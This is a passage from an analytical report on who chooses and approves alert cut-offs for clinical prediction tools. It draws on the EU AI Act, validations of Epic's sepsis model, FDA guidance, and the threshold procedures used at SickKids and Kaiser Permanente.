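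*Automation bias in the AI Act* similarly argues that the oversight rules, by focusing on providers, do not deal adequately with the context in which people use the software. In the example, that context is a four-hour wait that the maker may know nothing about.

### The case for leaving it to the maker

The maker has test data and may have tried several cut-offs on thousands of patients, whereas a hospital has no results of its own before it buys the software. If every hospital chose its own cut-off without that evidence, some would choose badly, and patients with the same score would get different treatment in neighbouring towns.

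This is a good reason for the maker to propose the cut-off, but a weaker reason for the hospital to adopt it without anyone there approving it, because the maker's data cannot show how long patients wait locally or how many flags the staff can handle. The hospital would also soon have its own data. A department with 1,000 arrivals a week would see about 50 patients a week who needed intensive care, enough to check the cut-off within a couple of months.

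Hospitals can also set stricter rules. Article 26 preserves their other legal duties and their freedom to organise staff and resources for oversight. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum that member states may exceed, whereas makers' duties are fully harmonised. If that is right, a country could require a more thorough assessment from its public hospitals, perhaps including a clinician's view of the cut-off, but could not add a similar requirement to the maker's duties under the Act.

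Changing the number in the software is riskier. If the instructions fix the cut-off at 20%, a hospital that lowers it is no longer following them. Under Article 25, an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. A change that the maker planned for and assessed would not count as a substantial modification, so a hospital should ask for an approved range of cut-offs before it signs the contract. Otherwise it can leave the cut-off unchanged and have a nurse check everyone who scores between 10% and 20%. That would catch most of the same patients, provided the software displays the scores.

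### The new timetable and the position of medical devices

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. It cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, so they will not move automatically if the standards are late again.

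Older software may be exempt for much longer. A system already on the market when the duties begin comes under them only if its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers copies sold later, so a private hospital could buy a triage tool in 2030 and owe none of these duties if the maker sold the first copy in 2027 and has not significantly changed the design since. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. It is less certain whether every public hospital counts as a public authority, because Article 27 uses a different term, "bodies governed by public law".

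Medical devices remain fully within the high-risk rules for now. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to move them from Section A of Annex I, where the Act's high-risk duties apply directly, to Section B, where they mostly do not. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that devices would keep the high-risk label but lose the meaningful obligations. According to MedTech Europe, the industry's trade body, the Council's preference for parallel rules prevailed. The final regulation moved only machinery to Section B.

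It did, however, tell the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where makers may follow equivalent device rules instead of parts of the Act. This could affect Articles 9 and 14, but it must not reduce the overall level of protection. Articles 26 and 27 are not among the parts covered, so the hospital's duties would stay as they are.

A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 to revise the device rules would also move medical devices to Section B. It does not appear to have become law. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the high-risk requirements would then apply to devices only if the Commission adopted a further act to apply them. Article 26 would also stop applying to devices. When the Omnibus moved machinery, it ordered the Commission to write the main duties of makers into the machinery rules, but not the duty to assign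 a competent overseer. If medical devices were treated the same way, the hospital could lose the one decision about oversight that the Act clearly gives it.

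## The Epic sepsis alert: a vendor's score with a cut-off chosen by each hospital

Epic Systems supplies the score for its sepsis alert and lets each hospital choose the cut-off. In the European example, the maker fixed the cut-off, and the hospital could adopt it without anyone there examining it. Epic is an American company whose electronic records cover 54% of US patients, according to its chief executive, cited in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

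### How the alert directs staff attention

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs look like those of many other conditions. The Epic Sepsis Model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes, so a hospital with 200 inpatients receives 19,200 scores a day. When a score reaches the cut-off, the software alerts a doctor or nurse. The scarce resource is staff time, because a nurse who checks a flagged patient has to leave the others.

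Epic released the first version in 2018 and recommended a cut-off between 5 and 8, according to the PcMED Project's *How Does a New Sepsis Prediction Model Compare*. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes a statement in which Epic explains that it did not fix one number because each health system has to balance missed cases against false alarms "for each type of user". A low cut-off suits a rapid response team, which wants to assess many patients, while a higher one suits the doctors and nurses on the ward.

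This is a good argument. In the basic rule, a false alarm does less harm (a smaller *H*) when it goes to a team whose whole job is checking patients than when it interrupts a nurse giving out medicines, and Epic cannot know which of them will receive the alert. But the argument assumes the score separates patients well enough for the choice of cut-off to matter.

### The Michigan validation

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version on 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations. The area under the curve was 0.63, which means that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring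 would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

Wong, Otles and colleagues found that, at a cut-off of 6, the model generated alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18% of the total. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. The 843 cases it caught made up 12% of the alerts, so there were about seven false alarms for each true one. The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases, compared with the roughly 18% that the hospital would have caught by picking the same number of patients at random.

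Epic objected that the researchers had picked a low cut-off and had left out the tuning that a hospital does before it starts using the alert. But the cut-off they used, 6, is within Epic's own range. It missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and a higher one would have missed more.

Epic's other, better point was that the alert identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert. If each check took five minutes, finding one of these patients would take about three hours of staff time, which some hospitals might accept. However, a retrospective study cannot show how many of the 183 would have done better with an earlier alert.

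MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, ran a randomised trial that favoured the model. It assigned emergency patients either to standard care or to care in which staff also saw the sepsis warning. According to Epic's account, reported in Siwicki's *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, patients with sepsis got antibiotics almost an hour faster and had shorter stays, and MetroHealth ended the trial early to turn the warning on for everyone in the emergency department. Epic's director of nursing informatics, Emily Barey, credited both the software and the team of doctors and pharmacists who responded to the warnings. The trial therefore tested the warning and the team together, and only among emergency patients. A mediocre score could well help in a department organised around the alert but still waste staff time on another hospital's wards.

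### Why a different cut-off could not fix the score

The cut-off determines which patients the alert flags, but it does not change the order in which the model ranks them. If many patients with sepsis score lower than many patients without it, a hospital that lowers the cut-off to catch more sepsis cases will also flag many patients who do not have sepsis.

If the scores of patients with and without sepsis form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, a model that catches 33% of cases and has an area under the curve of 0.63 will raise false alarms for 18% of patients without sepsis. The Michigan figure was 17%, so this simplifying assumption is close enough to be useful.

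| Sepsis cases caught | Other patients flagged, if the area is 0.63 | Other patients flagged, if the area is 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 18% | 1% |
| 60% | 41% | 6% |
| 80% | 65% | 17% |

To catch 80% of cases with the weaker model, a hospital would have to flag about two-thirds of its patients. At Michigan's rate of sepsis, a flagged patient would have about an 8% chance of developing it, compared with 7% for patients in general, so the alert would give staff almost no useful information. If the hospital raised the cut-off until only 5% of patients without sepsis triggered the alert, the false alarms would be bearable, but the model would catch about 12% of cases.

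A committee debating whether to use a cut-off of 5 or 8 with such a model is choosing among bad options, and it will not know this unless it sees data from its own hospital, because the vendor's results may look much better. Michigan's results were "substantially worse" than Epic's, partly because the two defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. An approver who saw only Epic's figures would not have known how much they depended on that definition.

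The model's performance also varies with a hospital's patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of nine hospitals in one network. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. A good result at a small community hospital would therefore be weak evidence that the model would work well at a cancer centre.

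An approver cannot judge the cut-off from the number alone. Wong, Otles and colleagues found that the model was poorly calibrated, so a score of 6 did not mean a 6% risk. Before a clinician can say whether a cut-off is acceptable, somebody has to use local data to estimate how many cases it would catch and how many alerts it would produce per shift. The approver also needs the authority to reject the score altogether, not just to choose a cut-off between 5 and 8.

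### Who may switch the alert off

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alert because nurses reported too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) then checked whether the nurses were right, using scores from 24 hospitals in four health systems. It applied a cut-off of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

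| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

With the cut-off unchanged throughout, the hospitals had 43% more alerts even though they had 35% fewer patients, and two weeks later the share of patients with an alert had reached 23%.

Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure whether the extra alerts were accurate. Some may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled planned surgery and the remaining patients were sicker on average. But even a correct alert can do harm if nobody is free to answer it. Many hospitals had also designed their sepsis response for bacterial infections, not a new virus.

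The study concludes that health systems have a responsibility to be able to assess and disable such alerts quickly. It suggests that a hospital's AI governance body could help, but does not say who should have the power to pause an alert, or who used it at Michigan. Pausing has the same effect as raising the cut-off above 100, so it is also a threshold decision, and it stops the true alerts along with the false ones. A committee that meets monthly is too slow for this. The nurses noticed the problem first, but nurses on one ward cannot see how the alert is performing elsewhere. The committee should probably agree in advance on a number of alerts per day that triggers a review, and authorize a named senior clinician on duty to pause the alert until the committee can meet.

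### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. According to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), this version dealt with the earlier criticisms of the method, including that the first version used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so the score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Epic also made it possible to adjust the model to each hospital's past data. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version.

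Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the newer version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had made the local adjustment. It outperformed the first version at every site and every cut-off. To compare the sites, the researchers found the cut-off at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases at each site.

| Health system | Cut-off that caught 60% of cases | Area under the curve | Positive predictive value | Alerts to check per case in the next 12 hours |
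|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 21 |

These results support Epic's view that no single cut-off suits every hospital. Michigan would have caught well under 60% of its sepsis cases with Emory's cut-off of 37, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's 14. Neither hospital could have told from the area under the curve how often an alert would be correct. MetroHealth had the highest area under the curve but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis was less common at MetroHealth.

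The 60% figure also leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, because the new model is unreliable then if no blood count is available. At Michigan these patients were 30% of all sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of the total, though some of the excluded patients were presumably ill enough for staff to notice without help. The study did not examine whether the alerts saved lives.

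Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, looked at 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston. They used the version without local adjustment and a cut-off of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation before a hospital chooses its own. Their results depended heavily on the method of counting:

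- Counting each patient once, by the highest score, the area under the curve was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for each true one.
- Counting predictions hour by hour, and asking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the area under the curve was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for each true one.

Most published validations use the first method, but the second is closer to what a nurse experiences during a shift. A committee that saw only figures from the first method might approve a cut-off that is unworkable on the wards.

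The two studies also differ on muting, which blocks further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend it because it greatly reduces the number of alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the area under the curve fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They explain that patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off a false alert early, which blocks the later, correct one. The local adjustment might have affected the results, and the two teams measured different things. Still, the length of the mute affects who gets attention as much as the cut-off does, and a hospital could easily leave that setting to whoever configures the software.

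A single cut-off also works differently for patients of different ages. At a cut-off of 25, the model caught 67% of sepsis cases among patients over 69 but wrongly flagged about a third of those without sepsis. Among patients under 34, it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of those without sepsis but caught only 35% of cases, a rough figure because there were just 54 cases. A hospital that looks only at its overall average would not see this difference, so it would have no reason to consider a lower cut-off for younger patients, which is partly a question of fairness.

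### Whether the FDA reviews such alerts

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, considers a sepsis alert to be a device. In 2016 Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four criteria from the definition of a device. Two of these are that the software supports a professional's judgement rather than giving a specific directive, and that it lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance issued in January 2026, states that software that analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alarm fails both criteria and is a device. The same applies to software that uses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to warn that a patient is deteriorating, which would cover many tools for allocating monitored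 beds.

Someone who has to act at once is unlikely to have time to check why the software raised the alarm, and the FDA notes that automation bias grows under time pressure. So the agency does not intend to enforce its requirements against a tool that estimates a patient's general risk of future heart trouble and meets the other criteria, but a tool that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours remains a device.

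The January guidance loosened the rules overall. The FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* points out that the FDA deleted a 2022 statement that any risk score for a specific disease fails the criterion about directives. The agency also said it would not enforce the rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Neither change exempts sepsis alerts. Officials explained at the FDA's public briefing in March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that urgency still counts under the criterion about independent review, and that the new leniency applies only to software that meets all the other criteria.

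The guidance is not binding, and many sepsis tools have run for years without FDA review, as MedCity News (2026) reports. In spring 2026 Bayesian Health became the first company to obtain clearance for an AI system that continuously monitors patients for sepsis, which implies that Epic's alert had none at that point. According to Bayesian's founder, the company and the FDA spent years on the definition of sepsis, performance in different hospitals, and the risks of missed cases and alert fatigue. A hospital's approver would want to know the same things about Epic's score.

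Innolitics (2026), a consultancy that republishes FDA records, lists the results behind the clearance. Across 7,732 encounters at four hospitals, the device flagged 79.4% of sepsis cases. The listed target required the lower end of the margin of error to be above 80%, but it was 74.2%. If the listing is accurate, the FDA cleared a device that missed its stated target for catching cases, so a public regulator also weighs such a threshold against other evidence. Such a review would stop a hospital from buying a score that barely works, but it would not settle the local cut-off, because the right number varied widely among the four health systems that used Epic's revised model.

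### Who is accountable inside the hospital

Without a regulator's review, the hospital is the main check. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal brief, analysed the survey in which 71% of hospitals reported using predictive AI. Of the hospitals that used it, 80% had models from the company that supplied their electronic records. They gave these answers about who was accountable for evaluating the models:

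| Accountable for evaluation | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| More than one of the groups below | 74% |
| A committee or task force for predictive AI | 66% |
| Division or department leaders | 60% |
| A clinical decision support committee | 56% |
| A designated senior executive | 55% |
| IT staff | 41% |
| None of these | 3% |

A quarter of the hospitals named four groups. Eighty-two percent of hospitals had checked at least some of their models for accuracy, and 79% had monitored some after introducing them, but only 58% monitored all or most of them. About half of the hospitals responded, and one person, usually the chief information officer, answered for each. The survey covered evaluation, but not who approves a cut-off or who is responsible for harm.

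Chang and colleagues compare this arrangement to the "three lines of defense" in banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check a financial model. Each line has a different job, and the auditors check the work of the other two. The comparison is somewhat generous to the hospitals, because the survey shows that they have several groups but not that those groups have divided the work.

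In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit founded by clinicians, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It recommends a formal governance structure that reports regularly to the hospital's board and could include executives, clinicians, IT and safety staff, and patient representatives. It also recommends that hospitals designate someone with technical expertise to lead the use of AI across the organisation. Under the guidance, hospitals should ask vendors how they tested a tool and whether they will tune or validate it on a local sample, and should name those responsible for monitoring it.

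The American guidance has a technical expert lead a team that includes clinicians, whereas England relies on a clinician's approval. The guidance is voluntary, and its recommendations on governance do not assign the choice of a cut-off to anyone. The certification described in 24x7's *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification* is also voluntary.

Shared accountability could leave nobody answerable. If four groups are accountable for a sepsis alert, each can assume that another has checked the local data. When a patient dies after scoring just below the cut-off, the committee can blame the department that asked for the alert, the department can blame the IT staff who configured it, and all of them can blame Epic. Epic can reply, as it did in 2021, that the hospital sets the threshold.

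No single person could have chosen a good cut-off for this alert. An analyst is needed to find out that 14 at one hospital is equivalent to 37 at another, a nurse to say how many alerts staff can handle in a shift, a doctor to judge the harm of late antibiotics and of unnecessary ones, and a manager to fund a team to respond. MetroHealth's trial succeeded with a response that several professions had designed together. An executive deciding alone might well choose a worse cut-off, although it would be easier to know whom to blame.

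The two arguments concern different jobs: proposing and testing a cut-off, and answering for it. A committee is better at the first, where expertise matters most. The second takes one person with the authority to refuse the cut-off, which a larger committee does not provide. A hospital can have both expertise and accountability if the committee recommends a cut-off, along with the alerts and missed cases it expects, and a named executive or senior clinician signs it. Just over half of the hospitals in the survey already had a designated executive, though the survey did not cover what that person could refuse.

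No study has compared hospitals that have such a person with hospitals that do not. But in August 2025, three years after Epic released the better model, more than 100 organisations were still using the original, which suggests that some hospitals lack one. Some of these organisations may have had good local results, since the old model reached an area under the curve of 0.84 at one of the four systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied. Others may have had several groups to evaluate the alert but no one whose job was to replace it.

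## SickKids and Kaiser Permanente: cut-offs chosen by clinical teams

Hospitals that use the Epic alert choose a cut-off for another company's model. Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) and Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which owns 21 hospitals, built their own models and involved the clinicians who would answer the alerts in choosing the cut-offs. Both explicitly considered how much work the alerts would create.

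### The procedure at SickKids

SickKids started a programme in 2023 to develop predictive models from its electronic records. According to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, each project needs a clinician willing to champion it and a steering group from several professions. The programme takes on a project only if knowing a patient's risk would change that patient's care.

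Once a model exists, data scientists run it on past cases and tabulate the number of alerts, the positive predictive value and the sensitivity at several cut-offs. The clinical team then picks a cut-off based on the model's accuracy and the staff available to respond. Some of the options come from the "number needed to alert", the number of alerts it takes to find one patient. The programme found that this made the decision easier for clinicians, probably because three alerts per patient is easier to imagine than a probability of 0.182.

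The model then goes through a silent trial, in which it scores current patients but nobody treating them sees the scores. The trial lasts longer if the outcome is rare or the model predicts far ahead. The clinical team decides when the results are good enough to turn the alerts on. It can also set a sensitivity or positive predictive value below which the model needs adjusting.

At SickKids, data scientists propose cut-offs and clinicians approve one. Clinicians see local evidence before they decide, and they can change their minds before any patient is affected. *A roadmap* does not report how the programme's models have affected patients, so the case for the procedure rests on its logic.

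### A worked example with 930 cases

*A roadmap* illustrates the choice with a hypothetical project covering 930 cases over ten months. The outcome occurred in 205 of them.

| Cut-off | How the data scientists chose it | Alerts | Patients found | False alerts | Patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.586 | Aim for two alerts per patient found | 72 | 39 | 33 | 166 |
| 0.192 | Maximise a standard statistic, Youden's index | 494 | 154 | 340 | 51 |
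| 0.182 | Aim for three alerts per patient found | 520 | 162 | 358 | 43 |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.586 to 0.192 finds 115 more patients and adds 307 false alerts, or about 2.7 false alerts for each extra patient. A team that prefers the lower cut-off must therefore think that missing a patient is at least 2.7 times as bad as a false alert.

If the score is calibrated and the team could have chosen any cut-off, the *H*/(*H* + *B*) rule gives a more exact figure. At 0.192, *B*/*H* is 0.808/0.192, so the team treats a missed patient as about 4.2 times as bad as a needless alert. This is higher than the 2.7 because 2.7 is an average over everyone between the two cut-offs, while 4.2 applies to patients right at the lower one, who are less likely to have the condition. At 0.586, *B*/*H* is 0.414/0.586, or about 0.7, so a team that chose this cut-off would be treating a needless alert as about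 1.4 times as bad as a missed patient.

Few clinicians would agree with that last statement if asked directly. It might still be defensible if each alert took a specialist appointment from a patient who needed it more. The arithmetic is useful because the team must then say whether alerts do that.

These ratios are approximate because the score in the example is not perfectly calibrated. Every patient flagged at 0.586 had a predicted risk of at least 58.6%, yet only 54.2% of them had the outcome. With only 72 alerts, the gap could be due to chance, but a silent trial would be a good time to check the calibration.

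As with Epic's alert, the right cut-off depends on who responds to the alerts. *A roadmap* describes a hypothetical model that predicts death and recommends a palliative care consultation. If the hospital has few palliative care specialists, the team might choose a cut-off of 0.586, which produces about seven alerts a month. If the doctors and nurses already treating the patient screened the alerts and called a specialist only when the patient seemed to need one, the team could choose 0.192, which produces about 49 alerts a month.

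That arrangement would find almost four times as many patients and spare the specialists needless consultations, but it would give the patients' own teams 42 more alerts a month. If those teams were too busy to look at the alerts, the extra patients would not benefit. So the clinical team is choosing both a cut-off and a plan for responding to alerts, and an approval that covers only the cut-off is incomplete.

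### Why a statistical default is also a value choice

Using a formula to set the cut-off may not let a team avoid these judgements, because several formulas are in common use and they can give very different results.

*An interpretable machine learning algorithm enables dynamic 48-hour mortality prediction* (Britsch, Britsch and colleagues, 2025) used records from a German university hospital to predict each day whether an intensive-care patient would die within 48 hours. It tried two standard statistics on the same predictions. The first, Youden's index, is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, where specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag. The second, the F1-score, combines sensitivity with positive predictive value.

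| Statistic maximised | Cut-off (predicted risk of death) | Sensitivity | Share of patient-days with an alarm | Alarms a day in a ten-bed unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youden's index | 2.1% | 85.7% | 29.0% | 2.9 |
| F1-score | 20.0% | 43.7% | 4.5% | 0.5 |

Under the basic rule, choosing a cut-off of 2.1% means counting a failure to flag a dying patient as about 47 times as bad as a needless alarm, while choosing 20% means counting it as four times as bad. An analyst who runs one formula rather than the other therefore decides for the hospital how much worse a missed death is than a needless alarm.

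Youden's index is less neutral than it looks. It gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, but these are percentages of two groups of very different sizes. Fewer than one in twenty patient-days were followed by a death within 48 hours, so missing one death lowers sensitivity far more than one false alarm lowers specificity. The index therefore gives a miss more weight when the outcome is rarer, regardless of its severity, and there is no medical reason to do this.

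Britsch and colleagues decided that the lower cut-off raised too many alarms and the higher one missed too many deaths, so they used both to divide patient-days into low, intermediate and high risk. This is reasonable, but it leaves open what staff should do for the intermediate group, which was a quarter of patient-days. Whether three alarms a day are too many for ten beds depends on the unit's nurses, and a retrospective study of records can't include their views.

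### How workload shaped Kaiser Permanente's cut-off

Kaiser's system, the Advance Alert Monitor, estimates the probability that a patient on an ordinary ward will need an unplanned transfer to intensive care, or die on the ward, within 12 hours. Kaiser first tried it at two hospitals, in South San Francisco from November 2013 and in Sacramento from April 2014.

*Incorporating an Early Detection System Into Routine Clinical Practice* (Dummett, Adams and colleagues, 2016) describes the preparations. A working group called "workload and threshold" had to decide how sensitive the alerts should be and work out the effect on clinicians' workload, while a nursing committee reviewed staffing. The checklist for going live included an acceptable number of alerts a day.

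The pilot hospitals agreed on a cut-off of 8% before they started. At that level the system found 25% of deteriorations, and staff had to evaluate 10 to 12 patients for each one who was deteriorating, a workload clinicians considered acceptable. Under the basic rule, a cut-off of 8% implies that a missed deterioration is 11.5 times as bad as a needless evaluation.

Executives also had a say. As Escobar, Turk and colleagues (2016) explain in *Piloting Electronic Medical Record–Based Early Detection of Inpatient Deterioration in Community Hospitals*, the executive committees of both hospitals reviewed the preliminary data and the plans before approving the deployment. Senior leaders worried that once a risk score appeared in a patient's chart, a doctor who ignored it could face a malpractice claim, and so could the organisation. They agreed to go ahead on condition that staff were trained and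 that hospitalists, the doctors who look after inpatients, approved the response protocols.

Kaiser also ran something like a silent trial for a few weeks before each launch. Selected doctors received the scores, which did not appear in the electronic record. This let the doctors finish the response protocols and see which kinds of patients reached the cut-off. After launch, South San Francisco averaged two alerts a day and Sacramento four.

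At a sensitivity of 25%, three out of four deteriorations happened without an alert, although staff could still call for help in the usual ways. Kipnis, Turk and colleagues (2016), in *Development and validation of an electronic medical record-based alert score*, report a higher sensitivity of 49%, at a cut-off that produced one alert a day for every 35 patients. They calculated scores every hour, rather than every six hours as in the pilot, which may explain part of the difference.

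Kipnis and colleagues also compared Kaiser's model with two others at the same workload. At one alert a day per 35 patients, a score called eCART detected 44% of deteriorations, and the National Early Warning Score, which nurses can calculate by hand, detected 40%. This comparison is more useful to a hospital than the area under the curve because the staff who will answer the alerts can see how many deteriorations each model would detect for the same effort.

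### The nurses between the alert and the ward

When Kaiser extended the system to its other 19 hospitals, it removed the scores from the screens of doctors and nurses on the wards, according to *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020). A team of specially trained nurses now monitors the alerts for all 21 hospitals remotely, around the clock.

When a patient's risk score reaches 8%, a remote nurse reviews the chart and contacts the hospital's rapid response nurse. The response nurse assesses the patient and talks to the doctor, who may order treatment, a transfer to intensive care or a palliative care consultation. The remote nurse then checks that the follow-up has happened.

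The system handles about 16,000 alerts a year, or roughly two a day for each hospital. Kaiser had to pay for dedicated nurses to make that workload manageable. *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), from AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, puts the staffing at 4.2 full-time response nurses per hospital. These nurses have no regular patients and have three hours to act on each alert. According to Dummett and colleagues, the plan for the 19 hospitals included a formal budget request for these teams.

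Kaiser's leaders could adjust capacity as well as the cut-off, whereas a hospital that cannot add staff has to fit the cut-off to the staff it already employs. A smaller organisation that copied the 8% cut-off without the nurses might get a much worse result, and it could not spread the cost of a remote team over 21 hospitals.

### What happened to patients

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) studies the extension to the 19 hospitals. The hospitals started at different times between August 2016 and February 2019, so the researchers could compare patients who reached the cut-off where the system was running with patients who would have reached it where it was not. The comparison group also included patients from the year before the first of these hospitals started.

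In the 15,487 hospitalisations where the alert led to a response, 15.8% of patients died within 30 days, compared with 20.4% in the 28,462 comparison hospitalisations. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, the hospital and trends over time, the researchers found that the risk of death was 16% lower with the system (plausible range 10% to 22%). They estimated that it avoided 520 deaths a year (plausible range 209 to 831).

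The study also looked for harm to patients whose nurses might have been busy answering alerts about others. Among ward patients who never reached the cut-off, the death rate was no higher once the system was running. They left hospital very slightly later on average, which could be because alerts took a little staff time away from them or for an unrelated reason.

This is encouraging evidence, but Kaiser did not randomise patients, and it randomised the order of only the first three hospitals. The researchers also found no clear change in the treatments or measurements patients received, so they could not explain how the system had saved lives. They accept that a wider change in the hospitals' culture might be responsible.

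The study also did not test the cut-off. Every hospital used 8%, so the results cannot show whether 5% or 12% would have saved more lives. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) evaluated another alert using regression discontinuity, a design that comes closer to answering that question. It compares patients just above a cut-off with patients just below it. These are the patients whose care would change if a hospital moved the cut-off slightly.

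RWJBarnabas Health (2026), a New Jersey health system, evaluated an arrangement similar to Kaiser's, using the Epic Deterioration Index, among 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. The software automatically notified a rapid response team when a patient reached the highest risk category. Deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and after adjustment the odds of dying in hospital were 18% lower. There does not appear to be a newer study of deaths under Kaiser's own system.

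RWJBarnabas Health says the system contributed to fewer deaths. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, more cautiously calls the result an association, which seems right for a comparison of patients before and after a change. The New Jersey hospitals sent notifications directly to the response teams, and the share of high-risk stays in which a team attended rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. The teams therefore needed enough staff to answer roughly one extra call for every eight high-risk stays.

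### Agreeing an alert budget before training the model

SickKids shows its clinicians a finished model and asks them to choose a cut-off. In *From Sentiment to Signal*, Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026) propose that the clinical team that will receive the alerts agree on an alert budget before anyone trains a model. The budget consists of the number of alerts the team can handle and the share of them that must be worth acting on, and it determines the cut-off.

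They give the example of an intensive-care unit with 20 beds, where the software scores each patient six times a day, for a total of 120 scores. If 5% of the scores set off an alert, the unit gets six alerts a day, or 2,190 a year. If only 20% of the alerts are useful, about five of the six are a waste of time. Suppose the unit will tolerate two alerts a day and wants at least one in three to be useful. The software may then raise an alert on no more than 2 of the 120 scores, or 1.7%, and its positive predictive value must be at least 33%. If no model can do that, the unit should not deploy one.

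Martin-Loeches and Cai stress that these numbers are only an illustration. They expect budgets to differ between units, depending on staffing, the urgency of the event, whether the alert interrupts people and the consequences of a miss. Units would also revise their budgets with experience.

One advantage is that engineers know to look for the model that finds the most patients within the agreed number of alerts, rather than the one that is most accurate overall. Another is that the team commits to that number before it sees the results, just as an English hospital sets its risk acceptability criteria in advance.

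However, a budget limits false alerts but not missed patients. With two alerts a day and one in three useful, the unit in the example would find two deteriorating patients every three days. It would miss one patient if three deteriorated in that time and four if six did, and would be within its budget in both cases.

A hospital could deal with this by combining the two approaches. The team would agree on a provisional limit on alerts, and the data scientists would produce a table like the one from SickKids, showing how many patients the team would miss under that limit and how many more alerts it would take to find them. The team might then keep its limit or ask management for another nurse.

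### Whether clinicians choose in their own interest

Both organisations rely on the people who answer the alerts to choose the cut-offs, and those people have a reason to want fewer alerts. In *Feasibility of wireless continuous monitoring of vital signs without using alarms*, nurses on a surgical ward saw no need for alarms if staff checked the trends properly, and one mentioned how many distractions nurses already had. *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi* describes nurses on a children's unit moving alarm limits to extreme values or switching alarms off to stop the beeping. These alarms came from monitors, not predictive scores, but the temptation is the same. Kaiser's legal concern adds another motive, since a doctor cannot get into trouble for ignoring an alert that never appeared.

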